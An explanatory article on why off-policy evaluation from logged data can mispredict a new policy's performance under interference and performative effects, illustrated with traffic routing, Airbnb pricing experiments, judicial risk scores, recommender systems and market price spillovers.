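# Interference and performative effects: why logged outcomes may not predict how a new policy performs

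## Why past outcomes may not describe a new policy

A decision policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Examples include a hospital's triage protocol and a program that picks the advertisements shown beside search results. An organization that wants to replace its policy usually has a large record of what happened under the old one, and would like to use that record to estimate how the new policy will perform before adopting it. Statisticians call this kind of estimation off-policy evaluation.

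Using logged outcomes to predict how a new policy will perform assumes that each decision affects only the case it is made for, and that conditions stay the same when the policy changes. These assumptions are often close enough to true. They fail when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, which statisticians call interference, or when people, prices or surroundings change in response to the policy, which machine-learning researchers call a performative effect. In either case, the logged outcomes reflect conditions that the old policy helped create, which will be different under the new one.

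### Reweighting the records of an old policy

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the example of a streaming service whose home page shows each visitor one prominent recommendation. The context, x, is the visitor and the circumstances of the visit. The action, a, is the item shown. The reward, r, is 1 if the visitor streams the item and 0 otherwise. The logging policy, π0, is the rule that chooses items while the service gathers its records, and π0(a|x) is the probability that it shows item a in context x. The log is a list of contexts, actions and rewards. The service wants to know how a new policy, π, would perform without using it on visitors, because a live test takes time and a poor policy spoils the visits of the people who get it.

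The standard estimator is a weighted average of the logged rewards:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Each record's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose its action divided by the probability that the old policy chose it. Suppose that for visitors of a certain kind the old policy shows a podcast one time in ten and a playlist otherwise, and that the new policy would show each half the time. Each podcast record then counts five times (0.5/0.1) and each playlist record about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). If a thousand records contain 100 podcasts, of which visitors streamed 30, and 900 playlists, of which they streamed 180, the weighted total is 150 + 100 = 250. That gives an estimate of 0.25 streams per visit for the new policy, compared with 0.21 under the old one.

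This is importance sampling, also known as inverse propensity scoring, and a few lines show why it works. Write p0(x) for the frequency of context x during the logging period, and μ0(x,a) for the average reward that followed action a in that context. The expected value of one weighted record is

Σₓ p0(x) Σₐ π0(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)] × μ0(x,a)

= Σₓ p0(x) Σₐ π(a|x) × μ0(x,a)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the average reward that π would earn with the contexts and rewards of the logging period. We call this average the logged-environment value, V_log(π). The estimator is unbiased for V_log(π), meaning that over many repetitions of the logging period, its estimates would average out to V_log(π).

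*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces the formula to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and notes that it needs no assumption about how rewards depend on contexts and actions. This is much of the reason for the method's popularity. But the method does assume that the function μ0, whatever its shape, is still correct after the new policy takes over.

### What the method takes for granted

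Four assumptions stand behind the step from a log to a forecast, and they fail for different reasons.

Overlap requires the old policy to have given some probability to every action that the new one might choose. If the service never showed audiobooks, reweighting its records can't tell us how audiobooks would do. Thin overlap is nearly as bad, because a few records then get very large weights. In one simulation with 10,000 possible items, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly at random.

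Hidden confounding occurs when something missing from the log influenced both the old policy's choices and the outcomes. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a well-known medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78 percent of patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83 percent. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93 percent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who recover more often with either treatment. An analyst whose log left out stone size would recommend the worse treatment. A policy avoids this problem if it randomizes its choices and records the probabilities, but the problem remains in logs where people chose for themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses this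 for language models, where whatever led someone to use one model over another may also affect how well the conversation went.

The statistician Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, requires that there be no interference and no hidden versions of a treatment. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) summarizes it as each individual having only one potential outcome under each exposure condition. If a study assigns people to ride a bicycle thirty miles a week, and some ride on hills while others ride on flat ground, the assumption fails because "bicycle riding" has no single effect on a given rider's weight. It also fails under interference, because a person's outcome then depends on what everyone else received. Douglas and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a home page with one slot and no interaction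 between users, but warn that it may fail on social platforms with network effects.

Stationarity requires the distribution of contexts, and of rewards for each action, to stay the same after the logging period ends. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, observe that the usual estimators measure how a policy would have performed in the past, and that these estimates apply to the future only if the environment doesn't change. Most of their examples are changes that no policy caused, such as people wanting different music at weekends.

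*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists SUTVA, no unmeasured confounding and overlap as separate assumptions, and there is good reason to separate them. Poor overlap and unmeasured confounding are problems with the records, and a large literature explains how better logging can fix them. But even if the old policy randomized over every relevant action and the logs include its probabilities, interference and non-stationarity can still ruin the forecast, because they are features of the world that the records describe.

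### The response gap

With the records above suspicion, two quantities remain to compare. The logged-environment value is what the new policy would earn if the world stayed as it was under the logging policy. The deployed value, V_dep(π), is what it earns once the world has responded to it. Let pπ and μπ be the contexts and average rewards that prevail after the new policy takes over. Then

V_log(π) = Σₓ p0(x) Σₐ π(a|x) × μ0(x,a)

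V_dep(π) = Σₓ pπ(x) Σₐ π(a|x) × μπ(x,a)

response gap = V_dep(π) − V_log(π)

The new policy enters V_log once, by choosing the actions. It enters V_dep a second time, by shaping the world in which those actions have their results. (Seasons and fashions move contexts and rewards as well, but they would do so under either policy. Hold them fixed, and whatever gap is left comes from the policy.)

Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing, made a similar distinction. A manager wants to know how the system will perform after a change, but from the log one can estimate only how it would have performed during the logging period "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". For five weeks they randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed to appear above the search results, and from 22 million result pages they estimated what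 other minimums would have produced. They also lowered the minimum by about 18 percent on a separate portion of traffic, and the measurements there closely matched the estimates.

The team had assigned individual page views to the slices without regard to who was searching, to keep reactions out of the comparison. No group of users consistently saw the lower minimum, and advertisers faced it on only part of the traffic. The check therefore confirmed an estimate of V_log but could not have detected a difference between V_log and V_dep, so the team recommended tracking user and advertiser satisfaction separately.

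### Two roads

Suppose drivers can reach a city by two roads. Road A always takes 40 minutes, and road B takes 20 + 40s minutes, where s is the share of drivers on it. Every driver obeys a navigation service, which has been sending a random tenth of them to B. At s = 0.1, road B takes 24 minutes, so the logs show that trips on B were 16 minutes shorter than trips on A. Overlap holds because the service used both roads, and there is no confounding because it chose at random.

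The service now considers sending everyone to B. The estimator gives each road B record a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each road A record a weight of zero, and estimates an average trip of 24 minutes. On the day of the change, s becomes 1 and road B takes 60 minutes. Trips were expected to be 16 minutes shorter than on road A, but they are 20 minutes longer. If reward is minus the travel time, V_log is −24, V_dep is −60 and the response gap is −36 minutes.

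The gap between predicted and true trip times is smaller for less drastic policies. If the service sends a share s to road B, the logs imply an average trip of 40 − 16s minutes over all drivers, but the true average is 40 − 20s + 40s².

| Share sent to road B | Actual time on road B | Average trip predicted from logs | Actual average trip | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the old policy) | 24 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0 |
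| 0.25 | 30 | 36 | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 36 |

The true average is lowest at s = 0.25. Moving there would lower it by 0.9 minutes, though the estimate from the logs was 2.4. Beyond s = 0.4, every policy does worse than the old one, but estimates from the logs still show gains all the way to s = 1.

Every figure in the log is correct. One more driver who switches to B at s = 0.1 saves 16 minutes. This is the direct effect, the effect on that driver alone when everyone else's route stays the same. The switch also slows the other drivers on B by a total of about 4 minutes, a spillover effect that no single record isolates. At s = 0.25, a switching driver saves 10 minutes but adds a total of 10 minutes to the others' trips, so the average stops improving. The arrangement is a variant of one that the economist Arthur Pigou imagined in 1920. *The price of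 anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) describes the original, in which one road has a constant travel time and the other slows as it fills.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who followed a navigation service from zero to 100 percent in ten-point steps. They measured carbon dioxide emissions, which partly reflect congestion. In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions were lowest when 20 percent of drivers followed Bing Maps, and at higher adoption they rose to 9.1 percent above the level with no navigation service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19 to 22 percent. The simulated services sent drivers in Rome onto major roads that were already busy, while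 those in Milan were sent onto major roads with spare capacity. Wide adoption therefore does not necessarily make a policy perform worse, and an analyst with records only from low adoption could not tell which city's pattern to expect.

### Why more records do not help

Statistical error shrinks as a log grows. The response gap does not. Because the estimator is unbiased for V_log, its expected squared error as a forecast of V_dep splits into two parts:

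E[(V̂ − V_dep)²] = Var(V̂) + (response gap)²

The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but the gap does not depend on n. On the two roads, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19.5 to 28.5 minutes with a thousand logged trips, and from about 23.6 to 24.4 with a hundred thousand. The true figure is 60 minutes, so the larger log only makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

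A more sophisticated estimator would not do better with the same records. Imagine a second city where road B is so wide that it takes 24 minutes however many drivers use it. At s = 0.1 the two cities produce identical logs, so any formula that takes only the log as input must return the same forecast for both, even though the right answer is 60 minutes in the first city and 24 in the second. In causal inference terms, the deployed value is not identifiable from these records, meaning that the data and assumptions together do not determine it. Identifying it requires outside information, perhaps a traffic engineer's knowledge of the road or records from days when s was different. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cautions that statistical tests typically cannot fully confirm identifying assumptions, which have to rest on theory or on other evidence about how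 the process works.

In principle, an analyst can handle interference by treating the entire pattern of assignments (who went where on a given day) as one action and reweighting by the probability of the pattern. *Off-policy causal estimation in networks* (Loomba and Eckles, 2026) shows that this remains unbiased when the old policy could have produced every pattern, but that the variance generally grows exponentially with the number of people whose treatments affect the outcome. If the old service assigned a thousand drivers independently, each with a 0.1 chance of being sent to road B, the chance that it would send all of them there on the same day is 0.1 to the power of 1,000, so no real log will contain that pattern. Useful estimates therefore need an assumption that limits who can affect whom. Even a log containing every pattern would leave out how people behave once they learn that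 the rule has changed.

### Where this touches AI systems

Developers have begun to evaluate language models in the same way. *OTROPE* (2026) treats a model as a policy that maps prompts to responses, and evaluates it from logs because live evaluation is often costly and risky. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which are models that take a series of actions. It trains a simulator on the recorded runs of other agents, then runs a new agent inside the simulator to estimate how that agent would score.

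Both methods estimate V_log by addressing the mismatch between what the old model did and what the new one would do. A simulator fitted to old runs will, at best, reproduce the world that the old agents met. That is enough for many tasks, such as writing mathematical proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many copies of a model are writing proofs. But suppose a few job applicants use an AI assistant to write their letters, and the log shows that they get more interviews. If every applicant then uses it, they can't all get more interviews, because employers still have the same number to give.

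### Four channels

The job applicants and the drivers on road B are competing for shared resources. Roads, hospital wards and interview slots have limited capacity, so each person who uses them leaves less for others. This crowding can happen even if nobody notices the new policy or thinks differently because of it, and it stops once the load is gone.

A policy can also affect people it was never applied to by changing prices. Buying more of a good under a new policy can raise its price for every other buyer. In the search auctions that Bottou and colleagues describe, the price of a click on one ad depends on the bids for the others, so when one firm changes its bids, its rivals' costs can change even if they keep their own bids the same.

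People can change their behavior in response to a new policy. Advertisers revise their bids when their returns change, and users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them. Theorists of performative prediction describe these responses with a distribution map, a function that gives the distribution of data that appears when a given model is in use. The responses can take weeks to build up, so a short trial may miss them.

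Lasting changes to the environment are the slowest to reverse. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call change caused by a system's own past actions active non-stationarity, as opposed to passive change from outside. A population's health depends partly on the treatments doctors could offer years ago, and a robot that has driven its motors hard has worn motors whichever policy controls it next. Such changes remain after the new policy is withdrawn, so a return to π0 may not bring back the outcomes in the old log.

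## Interference between people, listings and cases

A driver's trip time on road B depends on her own route and on everyone else's. Statisticians describe this dependence with potential outcomes, the results that a unit (a driver, a rental listing, a court case) would have under each possible pattern of treatment. Let Wᵢ be 1 if unit i receives the treatment and 0 if it does not. Without interference, unit i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(0) and Yᵢ(1). With interference, its outcome is Yᵢ(W₁, …, Wₙ), which can differ for each of the 2ⁿ possible lists of n assignments.

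Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, arrange these outcomes in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each list. For 20 units the table has 1,048,576 columns, and one run of an experiment fills in one of them. To learn anything about the others, an analyst has to assume that some columns resemble each other. Assuming no interference is a strong version of this assumption, because it allows only two different values in each row.

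The size of a unit's direct effect may depend on what the others received, so Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, average it over the assignments that the experiment could have produced. They define the spillover effect in the same way, adding up the changes that one unit's switch causes in all the other units:

direct effect = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(Wᵢ=1, others) − Yᵢ(Wᵢ=0, others)]

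spillover effect = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[Yⱼ(Wᵢ=1, others) − Yⱼ(Wᵢ=0, others)]

global effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0)]

The global effect is the difference in outcomes between treating everyone and treating no one. It is usually what an organization wants to know before it adopts a policy for all its users.

Hu and colleagues prove that if an experiment assigns each unit independently, the direct and spillover effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome changes as the treatment probability rises. On the two roads, with a tenth of drivers on B, the direct effect is −16 minutes and the spillover effect is +4, for a sum of −12. Moving one more driver in a hundred to B therefore shortens the average trip by about 0.12 minutes. The sum is accurate only for small changes like this one, and the global effect is +20 minutes.

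### Why randomization does not recover the global effect

Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike in every respect except the treatment. They are also alike in how many of their neighbors or competitors received it, and for that reason a comparison between them misses the spillovers. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model in which, leaving out random noise,

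Yᵢ = α + βWᵢ + γρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the share of unit i's competitors that received the treatment. If each unit has the same probability p of treatment, ρᵢ averages p in both groups. The treated group's average is then α + β + γp, the control group's is α + γp, and the difference is β. The global effect is β + γ, because treating everyone moves ρᵢ from 0 to 1 as well.

Interference can make an estimated effect too large or too small. Suppose that 40 percent of people catch a disease when nobody is vaccinated. When half the population is vaccinated, 20 percent of the unvaccinated and 5 percent of the vaccinated fall ill, and when everyone is vaccinated, 1 percent do. Even a perfectly randomized trial at half coverage finds a benefit of 15 percentage points, while the global effect of vaccinating everyone rather than nobody is 39 points. The trial's control group was already benefiting from other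 people's vaccinations. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out how to split such a benefit, following definitions by the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran. A vaccinated person in the half-vaccinated population is 35 points less likely to fall ill than someone in a population with no vaccination. Of this, 20 points come from other people's vaccinations and 15 from her own.

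Competition can make a comparison between groups overstate a policy's effect. Suppose a shopping site promotes half its sellers, and each promoted seller takes ten sales from an unpromoted one. If the two groups would otherwise have sold the same amount, promoted sellers will average 20 more sales than unpromoted ones. But promoting every seller would not raise their average sales unless it brought in more buyers.

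### How the weights multiply

Interference does further damage when the data come from a log, because importance weights have to cover everyone whose treatment matters. Imagine a town with 20 rental listings. Each day the booking site flips a fair coin for each listing to decide whether it gets a "recommended" badge, and the site wants to estimate average bookings if all 20 had one. If any listing's bookings may depend on all 20 badges, the weight for a day's record is a product of 20 ratios:

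weight = [π(W₁)/π0(W₁)] × [π(W₂)/π0(W₂)] × … × [π(W₂₀)/π0(W₂₀)]

On a day when every listing has a badge, each ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and the weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. On any other day at least one ratio is zero, so the weight is zero and the record adds nothing to the estimate. All 20 listings have badges on the same day about once in 2,900 years. The variance of the weights is 1,048,575.

A less drastic change of policy is easier to evaluate. If the old policy treats each unit with probability p and the new one with probability q, the formula that Loomba and Eckles give for the variance of the weight becomes

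(1 + Δ²)ⁿ − 1, where Δ² = (q − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

Raising the badge probability from 0.5 to 0.6 makes Δ² only 0.04. The table shows the variance of the weights under different assumptions about whose badges affect a listing's bookings. In the "separate contributions" column, each badge adds or subtracts its own fixed amount, regardless of the others.

| New badge probability | Only the listing's own badge | 20 badges, separate contributions | 20 badges, any combination | 200 badges, any combination |
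|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.19 | about 2,550 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Allowing for every possible combination is easy for a small change among 20 listings. With 200 listings, it is difficult even for the small change and infeasible for the large one. *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences* (2024) describes the same exponential growth for regions affected by their neighbors.

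Even if only a unit's neighbors can interfere with it, an experiment may contain too few useful observations to estimate the global effect. If each person has ten neighbors and a coin flip decides each treatment, the chance that someone and all ten neighbors receive it is 1 in 2,048, so a population of 100,000 would contain about 49 such people. With 20 neighbors, the chance is about 1 in 2.1 million, and the population would probably contain none. Karwa and colleagues prove that when an experiment's design ignores the network, the sample needed to estimate an effect like the global one can grow exponentially with the number of neighbors, and that no unbiased estimator avoids this without further assumptions about the outcomes. Effects averaged over the assignments that the design tends to produce need much smaller samples, which grow only polynomially with the number of neighbors.

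### Summaries of other people's treatments

Most applied work reduces these numbers with an exposure mapping, a rule that replaces the full list of assignments with a short summary for each unit. Common summaries are the share of a person's neighbors who received the treatment, whether that share passes some threshold, and whether at least one neighbor received it. Someone with ten neighbors has 2,048 possible patterns of treatment, counting her own. If only her own treatment and the number of treated neighbors matter, there are 22 situations, and if only her own treatment and whether any neighbor was treated matter, there are four. Each situation then occurs often enough that researchers can measure its average outcome.

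The summary has to be right, and the data can't confirm that it is. Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, points out that these mappings have two purposes, which researchers tend to conflate. One is to define a question, such as how vaccinating part of a household affects the rest of it. The other is to express the assumption that nothing outside the summary matters, which in this example would mean that no one catches the disease from people next door. The question can be a good one even if the assumption is false. Sävje shows that the usual estimators can then still be accurate for a different quantity, the average outcome over all assignments with the same summary, provided that the errors for different units are only weakly related.

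That average depends on the policy that made the assignments. For example, an analyst might record only whether at least one of a person's ten neighbors was treated, although the number treated also matters. If the old policy treated 10 percent of people, those with at least one treated neighbor had about 1.5 on average. Under a new policy that treats 90 percent, they would have about nine. The analyst's record is the same in both cases, so applying the old average to the new policy would use outcomes from people with one or two treated neighbors to predict outcomes for people with about nine.

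*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) measures this kind of error in simulations. The simulated network had 400 people with about four connections each. A tenth of the people received a treatment, which also affected their direct peers and the peers of those peers. The analyst estimated the global effect under one of three assumptions about how far the interference went. The true global effect was 72.65 in simulations where the spillovers added to the direct effect, and 7.26 in simulations where they worked against it. Typical error in the table means root-mean-square error, which combines bias with random variation.

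| Assumed reach of interference | Bias (true effect 72.65) | Typical error | Bias (true effect 7.26) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −32.21 | 38.68 | +23.92 | 27.54 |
| Direct peers only | −6.55 | 41.44 | +6.42 | 22.21 |
| Peers and their peers (correct) | +4.28 | 49.13 | +2.58 | 28.16 |

Estimates that ignored interference were almost 50% too low for the larger effect and more than four times the true value for the smaller one. But estimates based on the correct assumption had the largest typical error in both sets, because they averaged over few people in each category. With 400 people, a wrong but simple summary may be the better choice. In a much larger network, the random variation would shrink but the bias from a wrong assumption would remain, so the correct assumption would be more accurate. *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*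 (2023) found a similar trade-off when evaluating policies. Weights that allowed for any interference within a group varied widely, while weights that considered only how many members received the treatment gave biased estimates.

A wrong summary also matters more the further the new policy is from the old one. Loomba and Eckles show that when an analyst leaves out an interaction between two people's treatments, the resulting bias is proportional to the square of the change in treatment probability. The same omission therefore causes 25 times as much bias when the probability goes from 0.5 to 1 as when it goes from 0.5 to 0.6. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) addresses this problem by calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single figure.

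Even a correct summary may not show which policy to choose. Many published effects compare a world in which everyone has, say, half their neighbors treated with one in which no one does. But a policy that treats half the population at random leaves some people with mostly treated neighbors and others with hardly any. In *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks*, Loomba and Eckles (2025) therefore recommend estimating the average outcome each policy would produce, given the variation in treated neighbors it would create. This average is the deployed value V_dep, as long as people don't also change how they respond.

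### Airbnb's fee experiment

An experiment that Airbnb ran in March 2019 partly shows how large the error is in a real market. Airbnb charges guests a fee on top of the host's price. For six days, it raised this fee for treated listings and lowered it for control listings, and Holtz and colleagues compared bookings between the two groups.

They first sorted the site's listings into clusters of likely substitutes. A model trained on guests' search sessions gave each listing a position in a 16-dimensional space, placing listings that guests tended to view together close to each other. An algorithm then repeatedly split the listings into smaller groups, and they used clusters of at most 1,000 listings.

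Next they randomized the method of randomization, in what they call a meta-experiment. In 25 percent of the clusters, chosen at random, they randomized the fee separately for each listing, so a guest comparing similar places would see some with the high fee and some with the low one. In the other 75 percent, they randomly chose one fee for the whole cluster, so most of the places a guest was comparing had the same fee. The analysis covered 2,602,782 listings, with 647,377 in the first group and 1,955,405 in the second.

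The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were randomized one by one, and by 0.277 when whole clusters were randomized. The authors multiplied all bookings by a random constant to protect Airbnb's data, so only the ratio of the two figures is meaningful. The difference of 0.068 is 19.76 percent of the listing-level estimate, with a margin of error of 9.06 percentage points.

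The likely explanation is that guests who saw both fees switched to the cheaper listings. Each switch moved a booking from the treated group to the control group without changing Airbnb's total bookings. If Airbnb raised its fee everywhere, guests would have no lower-fee listings to switch to, so the listing-level estimate would overstate their sensitivity to fees. Hosts copying each other probably played little part, since only 21.3 percent of them had looked at another listing in their own area during the month before the experiment.

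Holtz and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound because guests also compare places in different clusters, so the cluster-level estimate probably still contains some interference. Interference seemed to account for more of the listing-level estimate in areas with many vacancies (28.65 percent) than in areas where rooms were scarce (12.05 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. A difference in that direction is plausible because even expensive listings find guests when a town is full.

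The published share is much lower than the one first reported. The working paper, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), attributed 32.60 percent of the listing-level estimate to interference, plus or minus 12.93 points. It analyzed 4,578,028 listings, including newer ones whose fees the experiment never changed. The *Management Science* version excludes these newer listings. Including them probably raised the share, because a newer listing in a high-fee cluster could gain guests from its more expensive neighbors. Those gains would have made the fee look less harmful in the cluster-level estimate, widening the gap between that estimate and the listing-level one.

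The working paper also describes a second meta-experiment, which tested a change to the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts. Interference accounted for 54.16 percent of the listing-level estimate, but this result was not statistically significant, even with 4,557,234 listings. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, so the treatment was weak. A company testing a milder change, or testing in a smaller market, could be unable to detect serious interference.

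### A judge who has seen the advice before

One defendant's treatment can affect another's outcome if the same judge hears both cases, even though defendants don't compete for release and no prices link their cases. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw a computed risk score in even-numbered cases and no score in odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question the standard analysis, which treats each case as separate, because how a judge uses the score may depend on how often she has seen it.

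They define responsiveness as the probability that the judge follows the advice when it differs from what she would have done without it. A judge who sees a score in nearly every case may make it part of her routine, while one who sees it only occasionally may ignore it to stay consistent. Responsiveness might also fall if the program labels more people high-risk than she can deal with, or if she learns of its mistakes. In each version of the model, showing the score in an earlier case can change the decision in a later one, which violates SUTVA.

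Suppose that after many cases responsiveness settles at b + as, where s is the share of cases in which the judge sees a score. Let ρ now stand for the change in her detention rate if she always followed the advice. The effect of showing the score is then (b + as)ρ. With b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 20 percentage points, a trial that shows the score in half of each judge's cases finds an effect of 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If one judge sees it in every case and a similar judge never does, their detention rates differ by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. A court planning to use the score in every case needs the second figure. Raji and Liu show that the gap between the two designs is aρ/2 in general. If too many high-risk labels wear the judge out, the gap changes sign and the half-and-half trial overstates the effect.

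The researchers who ran the Dane County trial had tested for spillovers and found none that were statistically significant. Their test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with a score the same, so, as Raji and Liu point out, it could not have detected an effect of the share itself. Raji and Liu also reran the trial's data with simulated judges. Changing how the scored cases were divided among the judges altered the estimated effect by as much as a factor of ten for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. These simulations assume the model of responsiveness is correct, so they show only how wrong a trial could be if judges behave this way. Trials that vary the share from one judge to another would be needed to test whether they do.

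### Recommenders that learn from each other

Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, describes interference between machine learning models. A platform choosing between two recommenders usually shows each one's suggestions to a random part of its audience. Even if no visitor affects any other, the recommenders may affect each other, because platforms commonly store all clicks in one database and train every recommender on it. The suggestions one recommender shows then change what the other later recommends.

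Jeunen simulated five methods choosing among 11 items, with click rates from 5 to 15 percent, over two million rounds. Some of the methods explore, meaning they sometimes try items that look inferior to learn more about them. Others are greedy and always pick whatever looks best so far. When all five learned from the same pool of data, the greedy methods did much better than two of the exploring ones, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. When each method could learn only from its own choices, Thompson sampling came first and ε-greedy rose from last place to second. In the shared pool, the greedy methods had benefited from discoveries that the exploring methods made while wasting recommendations on worse items. A platform that adopted a greedy winner and retired the rest would lose the source of those discoveries.

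The simulation is far simpler than any real platform, and Jeunen accepts that the error may be small when the competing programs are much alike. He knew of no study that had measured it in practice. Platforms also have good reasons to pool their data, since a single database is easier to run and gives every program more data to learn from. But their logs have the same flaw as the test, because a greedy recommender's logged click rate partly reflects data that the competing programs collected. Reweighting the log cannot estimate how the recommender would have performed without that data.

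## Prices and market equilibrium

In a market, treating one person can affect people who have no other connection to her, because it can change the price they all face.

*Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a program in the Philippines that pays a monthly sum to poor families with children raised the prices of perishable foods in some villages. Recipients bought more eggs, a common source of protein, and remote villages could not easily get more of them. Among children whose families received nothing, stunting rose by 11 percentage points, or 34 percent. The effects were stronger in more remote villages and persisted two and a half years after the program began. Studies of some other cash programs have found little or no effect on prices.

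The researchers could detect the harm because the experiment randomized whole villages, which left some villages with the old prices. Records from a single village would have been misleading, since children in recipient families would have looked much healthier than their neighbors partly because the neighbors were eating worse.

### A formula for the price effect

Munro, Kuang and Wager (2024) formalize this chain of events in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*. In their model, a participant's own treatment and the price determine both her outcome, such as income or health, and her excess demand, the amount she wants to buy minus the amount she wants to sell. The market settles at the price where excess demand averages zero, so that purchases equal sales.

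The price works like the exposure mappings of the previous section, because it replaces a long list of other people's treatments with one number. This is valid only if all spillovers pass through prices that the analyst can observe and each participant's influence on the price becomes negligible as the market grows. A subsidy to sellers on an online marketplace may well meet the first condition if sellers have no way to share it, but nutrition advice in a village may not, because neighbors can pass it on.

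Let s be the share of participants who receive the treatment and P the price. Write y₁ and y₀ for the average outcomes of treated and untreated people at that price, and z₁ and z₀ for their average excess demands. The price has to satisfy

s × z₁ + (1 − s) × z₀ = 0

If s rises slightly, the left side changes for two reasons. More people now have the excess demand of the treated, which adds z₁ − z₀ per unit of s, and the price moves. Let z_P be the change in average excess demand when the price rises by one unit. It is negative, because people buy less and sell more at higher prices. To keep the market in balance, the two changes must cancel:

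(z₁ − z₀) + z_P × (dP/ds) = 0

dP/ds = −(z₁ − z₀) / z_P

The average outcome also changes for two reasons. If y_P is the change in the average outcome when the price rises by one unit, then

change in average outcome per unit of s = (y₁ − y₀) + y_P × (dP/ds)

= (y₁ − y₀) − y_P × (1/z_P) × (z₁ − z₀)

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the spillover effect. The spillover is minus the product of three quantities: the outcome's sensitivity to the price, the inverse of excess demand's sensitivity to the price, and the treatment's effect on excess demand. It is zero if the treatment leaves buying and selling unchanged, or if outcomes do not depend on the price. It is large when z_P is close to zero, because the price then has to change a lot to rebalance the market. In the remote villages, z_P was close to zero because a higher price brought in few extra eggs.

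### New seed for tomato farmers

In a hypothetical town market, each farmer sells 20 crates of tomatoes a week at $14 a crate. An agency tries a new seed on a handful of the farmers. The seed adds six crates to a farmer's weekly harvest and costs her an extra $4 a week, so each farmer in the trial earns 6 × $14 − $4 = $80 a week more than the others.

If every farmer plants the seed, tomatoes have to become cheaper before the town will buy them all. Suppose that each $1 rise in the price reduces the town's demand by three crates per farmer, and that the harvest does not depend on the price. With profit in tens of dollars, the formula needs four numbers:

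| Quantity, per farmer | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on profit | 8 |
| Change in average profit if the price rises by $1 | 2 |
| Change in excess demand if the price rises by $1 | −3 crates |
| Effect of the seed on excess demand | −6 crates |

The price changes by −(−6)/(−3) = −2 dollars. The spillover effect is 2 × (−2) = −4, so the total effect is 8 − 4 = 4. Half of the $80 gain disappears because tomatoes are cheaper.

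As in the two-road example, this total is only a first-order approximation to the global effect, because it assumes that profits keep changing at the rate they do when the first few farmers plant the seed. When every farmer plants it, each sells 26 crates at $12 and pays $4, leaving $308, compared with 20 × $14 = $280 before. The exact global effect is therefore a gain of $28, or 2.8 in the table's units. This is smaller than the approximation, which applied the $2 price cut to the original 20 crates but not to the six new ones. A prediction based only on the trial's records would have been a profit of $360, so the response gap is −$52.

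The trial missed the fall in price because one farmer hardly affects it. In a market of 10,000 farmers, one more farmer planting the seed lowers the price by only 0.02 cents. She would therefore sell at almost the same price with or without the seed, which is why the direct effect holds the price fixed. But all 10,000 farmers sell at the lower price, and each loses 0.4 cents, or $40 in total. The total loss stays about the same in a larger market, because one farmer moves the price less but proportionally more farmers bear the change.

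The size of the spillover also depends on whose outcomes the agency counts. When the price falls, shoppers save what farmers lose, so an agency that valued both groups' money equally would find almost no spillover from a small expansion of the program, while an agency that wanted to raise farm incomes would have to count the farmers' full loss.

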